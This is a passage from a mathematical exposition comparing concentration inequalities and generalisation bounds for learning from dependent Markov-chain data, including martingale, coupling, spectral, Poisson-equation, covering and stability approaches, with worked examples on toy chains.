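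Suppose instead that each revelation uncovers b consecutive states. Given the past, two possible versions of a block can differ by at most LD in each of its b losses. Their last states are at most D apart, so the after-effects on later losses total at most LD(1 − κ)/κ. Each difference therefore lies in an interval of length

(LD/n) [b + (1 − κ)/κ],

and there are n/b of them. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then holds with effective sample size

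n_eff = nb / [b + (1 − κ)/κ]².

With blocks of length b = 1, n_eff is nκ² again. With b = 1/κ, there are only nκ intervals, each shorter than 2LD/(nκ), so n_eff is at least nκ/4. For the sticky chain, blocks of ten states give n_eff = 10,000 × 10/19² ≈ 277.

These blocks are adjacent and fully dependent, whereas the blocks of 75 had to match independent copies. The martingale argument does not replace blocks with independent copies, so it has no replacement error to control, and the block length does not grow with log n.

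The idea of partitioning a chain in this way is due to Paulin, who combined it with a construction by Katalin Marton. A Marton coupling joins two trajectories that share their first i − 1 blocks, differ in block i, and then each continue according to their own conditional distribution. Its mixing matrix Γ has as its entry Γ_ij the largest probability that the two still differ in block j. If each block is long enough to bring the distributions from any two starts within q of each other in total variation, then row i reads 1, 1, q, q², ... from the diagonal onwards. Its sum is at most (2 − q)/(1 − q), so with τ(q) for the required block length,

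n_eff = n / [ τ(q) ((2 − q)/(1 − q))² ].

For the sticky chain, blocks of six are the best choice and give 170. This is lower than 277 because Paulin's general bound treats the whole block after a change as different, although the two copies may merge partway through it. In return, the formula requires only a mixing time. Paulin shows that one effective example requires at most 9 t_mix steps, whereas the same method applied to single states gives t_mix². For the walker on the 3 × 3 grid (θ = 1, t_mix = 4), the single-state version in the 0-or-1 metric guarantees no effective examples, while the partition guarantees at least one per 36 steps.

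The same bound covers hidden Markov chains, in which the learner sees only a noisy reading of each state. The pair of state and reading is also a Markov chain and mixes no more slowly than the hidden chain.

### Range and variance

Hoeffding's lemma accounts for the rest of the gap. On the sticky chain, nM_t takes one value with probability 0.95 and another, ten units away, with probability 0.05, so its variance is 4.75. The lemma uses only the range, and a variable with range 10 can have a variance of up to 25. Martingale differences are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and the empirical risk has variance 4.75/n. This equals 0.25/526, exactly the variance calculated from the correlations, so none of the gap comes from the decomposition itself.

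Joulin and Ollivier obtain a variance bound that keeps this information. Let σ(x)² be half the expected squared distance between two independent next states from x. Given the past, M_t is a function of X_t with Lipschitz constant at most L/(nκ), so its variance is at most L²σ(x)²/(n²κ²), where x is the previous state. Adding over the trajectory gives

Var(R̂) ≤ L² max σ(x)² / (nκ²)

from any fixed starting state. They also divide σ(x)² by a "local dimension", which improves the bound when the noise spreads over many directions. For the sticky chain σ(x)² = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and the bound recovers 526.

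Their tail bound is less sharp. With V² for the variance bound, it is

P(|R̂ − E[R̂]| ≥ Lε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε² L² / (16V²))

up to a threshold, beyond which the probability decays exponentially in ε rather than ε². A normal distribution would have 2 in place of 16. This factor of eight cuts the sticky chain's effective sample size to 66, which matches the figure for independent blocks only by coincidence.

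Freedman's inequality, the martingale version of Bernstein's, does better here, using both the conditional variance of each difference and its largest size. For the sticky chain it gives a margin of 0.054 for one predictor and 0.10 for a thousand, compared with 0.074 and 0.13 for blocks of ten. But the analyst must know a bound on the one-step variance as well as κ.

σ(x)² may have no maximum, as in a queue with unlimited servers, where the number of departures per minute fluctuates more when more customers are present. If σ(x)²/κ is bounded by a function that grows at most linearly with distance, Joulin and Ollivier replace the maximum with the average under π. The starting state adds a variance term of order 1/n².

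### When κ² is the right power

The block argument shows that κ² is not the best possible power when the bound measures the losses by the diameter D. It is the right power when the bound measures them by the noise in a single step. Take

X_{t+1} = (1 − κ)X_t + ξ_t,

where the ξ_t are independent with variance σ², and let the loss be the state itself. Each noise term enters the sum of the states once at full size, then multiplied by 1 − κ, then by (1 − κ)², and so on. If n is much larger than 1/κ, nearly every noise term contributes about ξ_t/κ in total. The sum of n states therefore has variance about nσ²/κ², and their average has variance about σ²/(nκ²).

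This agrees with an effective sample size proportional to κ. Under π, the variance v of a single state satisfies v = (1 − κ)²v + σ², so v = σ²/(κ(2 − κ)), or about σ²/(2κ) for small κ. The average of nκ/2 independent draws from π would have variance (σ²/(2κ))/(nκ/2), which is again σ²/(nκ²). One of the two factors of κ in this expression comes from the variance of π, which is much larger than the variance of one step because a slowly contracting chain accumulates noise. Joulin and Ollivier's rule that n steps count as κn samples differs from nκ/2 because they bound the variance under π by σ²/κ, twice its approximate value here.

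The same distinction can improve the Azuma–Hoeffding bound. We used D in the single-state derivation only as the largest distance between two values of X_t with the same past, so we can replace it with the step width w, the largest distance between two states the chain can reach in one step from the same state. If X_1 is random, the term for X_1 still needs D. The binary-digit chain halves the state and adds 0 or 1/2, so κ = 1/2 and w = 1/2. Each M_t then has range at most L/n, as it would for n independent losses with range L.

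The gain can be much larger, as in the walk on strings of 100 bits, where κ = 1/100 and D = 100. If the loss is the share of zeros, then L = 1/100, and the bounds based on D give effective sample sizes of n/10,000 for single states and about n/400 for blocks. But two strings reachable from the same string differ in at most two positions, so w = 2, each M_t has range at most 2/n, and n_eff is n/4. This effective sample size is relative to independent losses spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas the share of zeros under π stays close to one half. The true variance of the average is about 1/(2n), and the bound allows for a variance of 1/n.

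### Unbounded noise and the entropy route

With normal noise, w is infinite and Hoeffding's lemma does not apply. A transportation inequality can take its place. Let KL(ν, μ) be the relative entropy, the average under ν of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. A distribution μ satisfies a transportation inequality with constant c if, for every distribution ν,

W_1(ν, μ) ≤ √( 2c KL(ν, μ) ).

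Bobkov and Götze proved that this is equivalent to a bound on moment generating functions: E[exp(λ(g(X) − E[g(X)]))] ≤ exp(cλ²/2) for every 1-Lipschitz function g and every λ. Normal noise with variance σ² in each direction satisfies the bound with c = σ² in any number of dimensions. A distribution on a set of diameter w satisfies it with c = w²/4, which is Hoeffding's lemma again.

If every row P(x, ·) satisfies the inequality with the same c, the proof goes through as before, because M_t is an L/(nκ)-Lipschitz function of X_t. From a fixed start,

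P(|R̂ − E[R̂]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nκ²ε² / (2cL²)).

Kontorovich and Raginsky prove a more general version that also covers dependence other than Markov chains. For the linear chain with normal noise, the exponent is that of a normal distribution with variance σ²/(nκ²), so the bound is essentially as tight as possible once n is much larger than 1/κ. For example, the chain X_{t+1} = 0.5X_t + noise with σ = 1 has an infinite mixing time, but at n = 10,000 the margin for a 1-Lipschitz loss is 0.049.

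The bound also holds for the chain with 100 coordinates, drift 0.9 sin(x_i) and κ = 0.1. The margin is 0.24 for a loss that is 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, and 0.024 for the average absolute value of the coordinates, which has L = 0.1 in the same distance.

Marton had used a transportation inequality for the whole trajectory in 1996, in what Kontorovich and Raginsky believe was the first concentration result of its kind for Markov chains. Measure the distance between two trajectories by the number of positions where they differ, and let μ be the distribution of the trajectory. For a chain with Dobrushin coefficient θ below 1,

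W_1(ν, μ) ≤ (1/(1 − θ)) √( n KL(ν, μ)/2 ).

This implies a tail bound. Let A be the event that R̂ exceeds its mean by at least ε, for a loss between 0 and 1, and let ν be the distribution of the trajectory given A. By definition, KL(ν, μ) = ln(1/P(A)). The sum of the losses is on average at least nε larger under ν than under μ, and changing one state changes that sum by at most 1, so W_1(ν, μ) is at least nε. Combining this with the earlier upper bound on W_1 in terms of KL gives P(A) ≤ exp(−2n(1 − θ)²ε²). Since 1 − θ is κ in the 0-or-1 metric, this is the same as the single-state bound, and the sticky chain has an effective sample size of 100.

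### Matrices of after-effects

Kontorovich and Raginsky organise these calculations with Wasserstein matrices. Let f be any function of the trajectory, and let δ_j be the most that f can change per unit of distance when only X_j moves. Entry V_ij of the matrix bounds how strongly a change in X_i, passed on through the random future, affects f by way of X_j. If D_i is the diameter of the space for X_i, the tail bound becomes

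P(|f − E[f]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −2ε² / Σ_i (D_i Σ_j V_ij δ_j)² ).

For a contracting chain, V_ij = (1 − κ)^(j−i) for j ≥ i and zero otherwise, so each row sums to at most 1/κ. Setting δ_j = L/n recovers the central inequality. For independent data, V is the identity matrix, which gives McDiarmid's inequality with its best possible constant. If the kernel changes over time and the metric is the 0-or-1 metric, V_ij is the product of the Dobrushin coefficients of the steps from i to j.

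The row sums can be finite even when a single step does not contract. In *Mixing and Concentration by Ricci Curvature*, Paulin (2014) defines κ_k as the contraction rate over k steps and replaces 1/κ with the sum of 1 − κ_k over k ≥ 0. His main example is a random walk that splits and merges groups in a partition of N objects. Its one-step rate is of order 1/N², but its spectral gap is of order 1/N, and the multi-step rates recover the order 1/N.

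Forecasting needs this extension even on the sticky chain. Its examples are pairs (X_t, X_{t+1}), and two pairs that end in different states always differ after one step, because each new pair begins where the last one ended. So κ is zero for the chain of pairs in the 0-or-1 metric. After k steps the pairs still differ with probability at most 0.9^(k−1), so the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 11. The effective sample size is n/121 = 83 for single pairs and 250 for blocks of ten. These figures hold for every loss on pairs, but they are far too pessimistic for the forecast "the same as now", whose losses are independent.

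*Convergence of the Adapted Empirical Measure for Mixing Observations* (Mirmominov and Wiesel, 2025) extends a bounded-differences inequality of this type to uncountable state spaces, in order to estimate the distribution of whole stretches of a time series, such as one day's hourly trading volumes. Its bound on the expected error grows like √(1 + 2S), where S is the sum of the mixing coefficients. Its bound on the probability of a deviation from that expectation depends on (1 + S′)², where S′ is a similar sum. If the coefficients shrink by a factor 1 − κ per observation, the bound on the expected error is larger than the one for independent data by a factor of order 1/√κ. The deviation bound then behaves like the one for a number of independent observations proportional to nκ², as in the central inequality.

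### Spectral bounds

Spectral methods treat the kernel as a linear operator and use its eigenvalues to bound the moment generating function of the sum. For reversible chains started in π, Paulin credits León and Perron (2004) with a sharp version of Hoeffding's inequality that replaces n with n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ), where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. For the sticky chain, λ = 0.9, so n is replaced with 526. The margin for one predictor is then 0.053, slightly smaller than the margin from Freedman's inequality.

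Paulin himself proves Bernstein-type bounds that use the variance of the loss. Let σ_f² be the variance of f(X_t) under π, s² = σ_f²(1 + 2ρ_1 + 2ρ_2 + ...) the long-run variance, C the largest distance of f from its mean, and γ the spectral gap. For a stationary reversible chain,

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −nε² / (2(s² + 0.8σ_f²) + 10Cε/γ) ).

For small deviations, this bound makes the sticky chain equivalent to 505 independent examples. For losses with small variance, it can be much better than any Hoeffding-type bound. The term 0.8σ_f² matters when s² is tiny. On the fast-switching chain, it limits the equivalent number of examples to about 11,700; without it, the number would be 190,000. For non-reversible chains, Paulin uses the pseudo-spectral gap, with larger constants. That version gives about 475 for the sticky chain. The original proof of the Bernstein bounds for infinite state spaces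 had a gap, and his correction requires n to be even in the reversible bound on such spaces.

These bounds are tighter than the martingale bounds, but they need stronger conditions on the initial distribution. If that distribution has density r relative to π, Paulin bounds the failure probability by the square root of δ, the failure probability under a stationary start, times the square root of the average of r² under π. For a finite chain started from a fixed state x, the simpler bound δ/π(x) is at least as good whenever either bound is below 1. On a continuous space, neither bound helps with a fixed starting state, because a single point has probability zero under π.

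Joulin and Ollivier use the walk on strings of N bits to show how much this can weaken the spectral bound. When the walk starts from a fixed string without burn-in, the spectral bound for the share of zeros behaves like 2^(N/2) exp(−nε²/4), while their bound is 2 exp(−nε²/8). For N = 100, ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, the spectral bound requires about 60,000 steps, theirs about 12,000, and the Azuma–Hoeffding bound with w = 2 about 3,000. The last two bounds cover only deviations from the mean of R̂, so the starting bias must be added.

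Spectral bounds also fail for the binary-digit chain, which has no spectral gap. The spectral inequalities apply only to sums of functions of single states, while the martingale inequalities apply to any function of the trajectory that changes little when one state changes, including the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over a class.

### The Poisson equation

Another martingale comes from looking at the infinite future instead of the remaining steps. Let f(x) = ℓ_h(x) − R(h), and let g(x) be the total of f that the chain can be expected to accumulate from x onwards, starting with f(x) itself. Write Pg(x) for the expected value of g one step later. Then g − Pg = f, which is the Poisson equation. Substituting it into the sum of f along the trajectory gives

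Σ f(X_t) = Σ [g(X_{t+1}) − Pg(X_t)] + g(X_1) − g(X_{n+1}),

with both sums running from t = 1 to n. The bracketed terms are martingale differences. The two remaining terms account for the start and the end of the trajectory. On the sticky chain, g is 5 in state 1 and −5 in state 0, so they add at most 10/n = 0.001 to the error of the average.

Kachaiev and colleagues use this method, which goes back to Gordin in 1969 and to Glynn and Ormoneit in 2002, for losses and features that take values in a vector space of any dimension. Suppose the k-step distribution from every start approaches π at least as fast as Cρ^k, where the distance here is twice the total variation distance. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of f along the trajectory has length at most

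(2C max|f| / (1 − ρ)) [ √( 2 ln(2/δ)/n ) + 1/n ].

The effective sample size depends on the square of 1 − ρ, just as it depends on the square of κ. For the sticky chain, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, and the bound gives an effective sample size of 25 rather than 100. The factor of four arises because the theorem limits only the length of each vector difference. It allows a length of up to 2 max|g| = 10 in any direction, while the actual scalar differences always lie in an interval of total length 10.

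### Distances chosen to fit the loss

Chen, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*, let the analyst choose the distance. They fix a set of test functions and measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in expectation over that set. Total variation (up to a factor of 2), W_1 and the kernel distances are all special cases. Let Γ be the sum of the distances from π after 1, 2, 3, ... steps, for the worst starting state, and let m be the factor by which the set of test functions must grow to include the loss. Their theorem, for any start and without reversibility, has the form

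P(|R̂ − R| > ε) ≤ 2 exp( −2(nε − a)² / (na²) ), for nε > a,

with a equal to the range of the loss plus mΓ.

The printed value of a is too small. Consider a symmetric two-state chain with switching probability 0.25, a loss that is 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and test functions between −1 and 1. Then Γ = 1, m = 1/2 and a = 1.5, so the bound gives an effective sample size of n/2.25. But by the central limit theorem, the average loss is approximately normal with the variance of an average over n/3 independent examples, and for large n its tail exceeds the bound. Comparing two futures through π adds mΓ for each, so a should be the range plus 2mΓ. In this example, a is then 2 and the effective sample size is n/4, which equals nκ².

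With that change, the theorem requires only a weaker form of convergence when the loss is smoother. For a bounded Lipschitz loss, the test functions need only be bounded and Lipschitz. The theorem is still restrictive because it takes the worst case over starting states. In the linear chain with unbounded noise, starts further out take longer to approach π, so Γ is infinite for all the usual sets of test functions. The transportation version doesn't have this problem.

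The table gives each route's effective sample size on the sticky chain, for losses that depend on a single state. "Any" start means the bound either centres on E[R̂] or includes the starting bias.

| Route | n_eff, sticky chain | Start | Reversible chain needed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average | 526 | π | no | finite variance; Chebyshev tail only |
| Independent blocks of 75 | 66 | π | no | bounded |
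| Martingale, single states | 100 | any | no | Lipschitz, bounded space or steps |
| Martingale, blocks of ten | 277 | any | no | Lipschitz, bounded space |
| Marton coupling, from mixing time | 170 | any | no | bounded |
| Transportation inequality | 100 | fixed state | no | Lipschitz, may be unbounded |
| Joulin–Ollivier tail bound | 66 | fixed state | no | Lipschitz, bounded steps |
| Spectral, Hoeffding type | 526 | π | yes | bounded |
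| Spectral, Bernstein type | 505 (small deviations) | π | yes | bounded |
| Poisson equation | 25 | any | no | bounded, may be a vector |
| Chosen test functions, corrected | 100 | any | no | bounded, within a multiple of the test set |

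## From one predictor to a whole class

Like Hoeffding's inequality, every inequality in the table above applies only to a predictor fixed before seeing the data. Suppose the binary-digit chain starts in π, and the class contains one predictor for every finite set of points in [0, 1], which is right at those points and wrong everywhere else. Every predictor in the class has risk 1. If we fix one in advance, the trajectory misses its finite set with probability 1, so its empirical risk is also 1 and the gap is zero. But a learner who has seen the trajectory can pick the predictor whose set is the visited states, which has empirical risk 0.

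Lipschitz losses limit this kind of memorising. If a 1-Lipschitz loss is zero at every visited state, then at any other state it is at most the distance to the nearest visited one. The union bound still does not apply directly to an infinite class of such losses, but it does apply to a finite set of predictors chosen so that every other predictor is close to at least one of them.

### Covering an infinite class

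The distance between two predictors is the largest difference between their outputs at any input. A cover of radius r is a finite set of predictors such that every predictor in the class lies within distance r of one of them. The covering number N(r) is the size of the smallest such set, and a class is totally bounded if N(r) is finite for every r.

If a predictor has d adjustable parameters, each in a bounded range, and depends smoothly on them, N(r) grows like (1/r)^d, so its logarithm grows only like d ln(1/r). Classes that can't be described by a finite list of parameters can also have finite covers. One example is the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. We can round each function's values at 21 equally spaced points down to multiples of 0.05 and join the rounded values by straight lines. The rounded value changes by at most 0.05 between neighbouring points, so this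 produces at most 21 × 3^20, or about 7 × 10^10, piecewise-linear functions, which form a cover of radius 0.1. The logarithm of this count is about 25, less than four times the logarithm of 1,000.

Sandrić and Šebek's examples of totally bounded classes include functions of bounded variation, with the average difference as the distance. Two such functions can be close on average but far apart at a point the trajectory may visit. A distance that also compares slopes is too strict for some classes. For example, the functions |x − a| and |x − b| have opposite slopes between a and b, however close a and b are, so the class of all such functions has no finite cover at small radii.

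Now suppose that the loss in any state changes by at most L̄ times the distance between predictors. Let h be any predictor in the class and g the nearest member of the cover. Their risks differ by at most L̄r, and so do their empirical risks. Therefore

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ |R̂(g) − R(g)| + 2L̄r.

This step holds for every trajectory, so dependence plays no part in it. With r = ε/(4L̄), the last term is ε/2, and it is enough to keep the gaps of the cover's members below ε/2. For a contracting chain, the union bound and the bounded-differences inequality of the previous section give

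P(some predictor in the class has a gap above ε) ≤ 2 N(ε/(4L̄)) exp(−nκ²ε² / (2L²D²)),

apart from the small starting bias.

The arithmetic for the selected predictor is the same as for independent data. If its empirical risk is within ε of the lowest in the class, and the gap between risk and empirical risk is at most ε for every predictor in the class, then the selected predictor's risk is at most 3ε above the lowest risk in the class.

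### The Sandrić–Šebek theorem

Sandrić and Šebek prove a result of this form under four assumptions:

- (A1) The labelled states form a complete, separable metric space, and the distances between them are bounded.
- (A2) The labels are real numbers, and the class of predictors is totally bounded.
- (A3) The loss of h_1 in state z_1 differs from the loss of h_2 in state z_2 by at most L times the distance between the states plus L̄ times the distance between the predictors.
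- (A4) The labels are bounded, and the chain of labelled states has a contraction rate κ > 0.

The last assumption implies that the Wasserstein distance to π after t steps is at most C_1(1 − κ)^t from every start. The diameter D always works as C_1. The theorem says that, for any initial distribution, a predictor within ε of the lowest empirical risk has a risk within 5ε of the best in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, once n is at least the larger of

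16 C_1 L / (εκ) and 128 C_1² L² ln( N(ε/(4L̄)) / δ ) / (ε²κ²).

For the binary-digit chain, take L = 1, C_1 = 1 and κ = 1/2, with a cover of 1,000 predictors, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first expression is 320 and the second is about 507,000, so the theorem requires about half a million points to guarantee an excess risk below 0.5.

Very little of this is due to dependence. By the bounded-differences inequality, about 2,100 points are enough to bring the empirical risk of every predictor in the cover within 0.1 of its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same accuracy with 530 independent examples, so dependence accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of about 240 comes from the constants in the theorem.

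The proof, which uses the Poisson equation, shows where they arise. It loses a factor of two in the margin at four places, and each loss multiplies the required sample size by four.

The proof needs half of ε for the distance between a predictor and the cover. With that included, the bounded-differences inequality needs about 8,500 points for the whole class. Another factor of two comes from taking C_1 = 1, although no start is further than 1/2 from π. The proof also sets aside half of the remaining margin for the two end terms of the martingale decomposition, which are only of order 1/n. It adds the last factor of two unnecessarily when it substitutes the bound on the solution of the Poisson equation. The 5ε is also loose, since the arithmetic above gives 3ε.

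For the binary-digit chain, we can avoid even the factor of four for dependence by using the step width of 1/2 instead of the diameter, as in the previous section. The requirement then falls to roughly that for independent data.

The class determines how fast the sample size grows as ε shrinks. For functions of d variables with Hölder exponent γ, meaning that values differ by at most a constant times the distance to the power γ, the paper quotes a bound on ln N(r) of order r^(−2d/γ). The sample size is then of order ε^(−(2+2d/γ)). The classical bound of Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov has d/γ in place of 2d/γ, which improves both orders. The paper notes that the order is the same for chains that satisfy Doeblin's condition, but that an earlier result for irreducible chains with a start-dependent rate of convergence requires ε^(−(4+4d/γ)). The earlier bound has √n in the exponent where the others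 have n, and for the sticky chain with n = 10,000 it gives no 95 per cent guarantee for even one predictor. The doubling of the exponent of ε seems to come from the method, since blocks of logarithmic length lose far less.

The second theorem assumes that every predictor in the class has risk at least m, and shows that R(h) ≤ (1 + α)R̂(h) + ε for all h, at a sample size of order ε^(−(1+d/γ)). This assumption makes the problem easier than the theorem suggests. If the gap between R(h) and R̂(h) is below mα/(1 + α) for every h, then R̂(h) is at least R(h)/(1 + α), so R(h) ≤ (1 + α)R̂(h) holds without the ε. For example, with m = 0.2 and α = 1, a gap of 0.1 is enough.

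### Predicting the next state

In forecasting, the loss depends on the pair (X_t, X_{t+1}), as in the squared error (X_{t+1} − h(X_t))². Every state except the first and last now enters two terms of the empirical risk, once as the input and once as the answer. Suppose the loss is L_x-Lipschitz in the input and L_y-Lipschitz in the answer. When we add up the after-effects of changing one state, as in the previous section, each martingale difference has range at most

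(L_x + L_y) D / (nκ).

If both constants equal L, this is twice the earlier range, so the margin at most doubles and the effective sample size shrinks by at most a factor of four. The rest of the argument, including the cover, stays the same.

For the binary-digit chain, the best forecast is x/2 + 1/4. If predictors have slope at most 1/2 and outputs between 0 and 1, squared error has L_x = 1 and L_y = 2. With a step width of 1/2, it then takes about 4,800 points to keep the average loss of each of 1,000 predictors within 0.1 of its expected value.

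Doubling is too pessimistic for losses that can change by at most 1 in total. On the sticky chain, it would give an effective sample size of 25. Treating the pairs as a chain gave 83, because a pair's loss changes by at most 1 even when both of its states change.

### Kernel least squares from an arbitrary start

Kachaiev and colleagues analyse a specific forecasting method in *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*. The target is the conditional mean f*(x), the expected next state given the present state x. It minimises squared-error risk, and the excess risk of any other predictor f is the average of (f − f*)² under π.

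The method predicts w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a feature vector of the kind used for kernel-induced distances. It chooses w to minimise

(1/n) Σ (X_{t+1} − w·φ(X_t))² + λ|w|².

The penalty λ|w|² keeps the coefficients small. The forecast at x is a weighted sum of the kernel values φ(X_t)·φ(x), and computing the weights requires solving n linear equations.

The chain may start anywhere but must be uniformly geometrically ergodic, with constants C and ρ. The features must be bounded, and the noise must have moments that grow no faster than those of an exponential variable. If the features can approximate any f*, the excess risk converges to zero along almost every trajectory, provided λ tends to zero slowly enough that ln n/(λ²n) also tends to zero.

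A rate requires more, namely that f* is exactly w*·φ(x) for some w*. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most of order

(C/(1 − ρ))² ln(6/δ)/(λn) + λ|w*|²,

plus a smaller term from the ends of the trajectory. With λ of order 1/√n, this gives a rate of n^(−1/2), which the authors note is optimal for independent data under analogous assumptions. They also extend it to vector-valued states and to the Koopman operator, which maps each function of the state to its expected value one step later.

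Dependence leaves the rate alone and changes the constant. The authors think the square of 1/(1 − ρ) is probably an artefact of their proof, since the variance of a trajectory average grows only like 1/(1 − ρ). The size of the effect depends on λ. If λ is a fixed multiple of 1/√n, a factor of 100 (for ρ = 0.9) multiplies 1/√n, and offsetting it takes 10,000 times as much data. But the theorem also requires λ to be at least

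(8CB²/(1 − ρ)) [√(2 ln(6/δ)/n) + 1/n],

where B is the largest length of a feature vector. At this smallest permitted value, both terms of the bound are of order C/((1 − ρ)√n). The factor is then 10, and it takes 100 times as much data to offset, in line with the κ² of the martingale bounds.

The minimum value of λ is large in practice. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9, B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 2.5. A penalty that large shrinks every component of the least-squares solution to at most 29 per cent of its unpenalised size. The trajectory would need about six million steps for the theorem to apply with λ = 0.1.

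The noise X_{t+1} − f*(X_t) has mean zero given the whole past, so its contribution to the error is a sum of martingale differences, and its size doesn't depend on ρ. The mixing factor multiplies only the error in estimating averages of the features. To bound that error, the proof uses the largest possible value of the difference between f* and the best penalised predictor. The mean square of that difference is at most λ|w*|², which tends to zero, so a sharper argument could reduce the effect of slow mixing on the bound.

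In its experiments, the paper uses chains X_{t+1} = F(X_t) + noise, where F is a straight line plus sine and cosine waves and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. It fits 25 predictors with a Gaussian kernel to between 100 and 10,000 consecutive states of one trajectory. For comparison, it also trains on states sampled at random from a trajectory of 150,000 steps, which stand in for independent draws from π. It tests on a separate trajectory and on a second random sample, with the true F as a benchmark.

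When π had one peak and the chain mixed fast, the two kinds of training data gave almost the same error at every sample size. With two peaks and fast mixing, the predictors trained on the trajectory improved more slowly but reached the same final error. With two unequal peaks and rare crossings between them, a predictor could stay biased towards the larger peak for a long time, and its error was erratic until the trajectory had covered both peaks.

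This agrees qualitatively with the theory but doesn't test its constants, because λ was chosen by cross-validation rather than from the theorem's minimum. Also, if F has a sloping linear part, the chain is not uniformly ergodic on the whole line, since it takes longer to return from starting points further out.

### Covers at many scales

A single cover gives a loose bound for rich classes. For 1-Lipschitz losses on an interval, ln N(r) is of order 1/r, so reducing the radius r lowers the approximation error but increases the union bound term. The best choice of r gives a margin of order n^(−1/3), even for independent data.

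Chaining does better by using a sequence of ever finer covers. It splits each predictor's gap into the gap of a crude approximation and a series of corrections, each going from one cover to the next. There are many possible corrections at a fine scale r, but each involves two losses that differ by only about r, so its fluctuations are small. The corrections at scale r contribute about r√(ln N(r)/n). Adding these over all scales gives the integral of √(ln N(r)) over r, divided by √n. For the 1-Lipschitz losses the integral is finite, so the margin is of order n^(−1/2).

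Generic chaining, due to Michel Talagrand, refines this by letting the approximations adapt to each part of the class. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* combines it with the coupling argument for β-mixing sequences. If β(k) ≤ k^(−ζ) with ζ > 4, the excess risk of the empirical risk minimiser is of order √(ln m/m) for a fixed class, where the effective sample size m is

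m = n^((ζ−4)/(ζ+2)).

The theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer, for which the excess risk grows like the square root of the number of inputs. The paper acknowledges that people don't train such networks by exact empirical risk minimisation. The guarantee requires a lot of data when mixing is only polynomial. At ζ = 10, a trajectory of 10,000 steps has m = 100, and the guarantee fails with probability up to 0.13.

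Contraction in Wasserstein distance makes chaining harder, because the difference between two L-Lipschitz losses may be 2L-Lipschitz even if the losses are never more than r apart, however small r is. But the expected value of this difference after k steps varies between starting states by at most the smaller of 2r and 2L(1 − κ)^k D. Summing over k gives a bound of about (2r/κ)(1 + ln(LD/r)). The corrections therefore still shrink in proportion to r, up to a logarithmic factor, and for the class of all 1-Lipschitz losses on an interval the margin is of order 1/(κ√n).

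### Random signs on dependent data

Another way to handle the whole class at once is to bound the largest gap over its predictors. Moving one state by a distance d changes every predictor's gap, and therefore the largest gap, by at most Ld/n. By the bounded-differences inequality, the largest gap is then close to its mean with high probability, with the same effective sample size as for a single predictor. We still need to bound the mean.

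For independent data, symmetrisation does this by means of Rademacher complexity. Truong (2022), in *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets*, attaches the random signs directly to the states of the trajectory, without cutting it into blocks. For functions between −1 and 1 and a chain started in π, Truong's lemma states that

mean largest gap ≤ 2 × (mean largest signed average) + √(2/(γ*n)),

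where γ* is the absolute spectral gap and a signed average is (1/n) Σ s_t f(X_t) with random signs s_t.

This inequality cannot hold for every class, because its last term does not depend on the size of the class. A counterexample is 100 independent sticky chains run side by side as one chain, with a class of 100 functions, the j-th equal to +1 or −1 according to the state of the j-th chain. The combined chain still has γ* = 0.1. With n = 10,000, each average has a standard deviation of 0.044, and the largest of the 100 deviations from the mean is about 0.12 on average. The random signs remove the correlation, so the signed averages have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and twice their largest value is about 0.055 on average. The last term is 0.045, so the right-hand side is 0.10, below the 0.12 it should exceed. A correct version needs either a dependence factor that multiplies the complexity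 term or the independent blocks of Mohri and Rostamizadeh.

### Stability of the learning algorithm

Stability arguments use the algorithm's sensitivity to single training examples instead of a measure of the class. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) calls an algorithm γ-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes its loss at every test point by at most γ. For example, penalised least squares has γ of order 1/(λn) when the data are bounded. With independent examples, stability keeps the average gap between risk and empirical risk small, because swapping a training example with a fresh one changes the loss by at most γ. For losses between 0 and 1, one replacement also changes the gap by at most 2γ + 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies.

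On a trajectory, replacing X_t alone does not remove its influence, because its neighbours still contain information about it. *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* (2019) analyses the case where each example depends on at most Δ others. Removing one example's influence then takes 2(Δ + 1) changes, each of which contributes at most γ to the bound.

A Markov chain has no such limit on dependence, but we can treat states more than b steps apart as independent and add an error of at most 3β(b + 1). For the sticky chain with γ = 1/n and b = 50, this bounds the mean gap by about 0.025. Deviations from the mean are the larger problem because changing one state alters ten on average. This makes the sensitivity 2γ + 1/n ten times larger and raises the margin at 95 per cent confidence from 0.037 to 0.37.

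The difficulty comes from dependence in the data rather than in the order of training. *Stability and Generalization for Markov Chain Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2022) studies training in which a Markov chain chooses the next example from a fixed dataset. In that setting, replacing one example leaves the others unchanged, and the stability bounds match those for independent sampling without any assumption on the chain.

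*The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) uses a different notion of stability for algorithms that process a trajectory one state at a time. It requires the learner's parameters to change little from one step to the next. The current parameters are then nearly the same as those from b steps earlier, which are nearly independent of the current state if the chain mixes within b steps. This argument doesn't involve replacing an example, so it doesn't have to account for how a replacement would change later states.

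### Classification with 0-or-1 loss

The 0-1 loss used in classification jumps when the state crosses the predictor's decision boundary. It also jumps when the predictor changes slightly, because one predictor is right and the other wrong at any state between their two boundaries. Assumption (A3) therefore fails both as the state varies and as the predictor varies.

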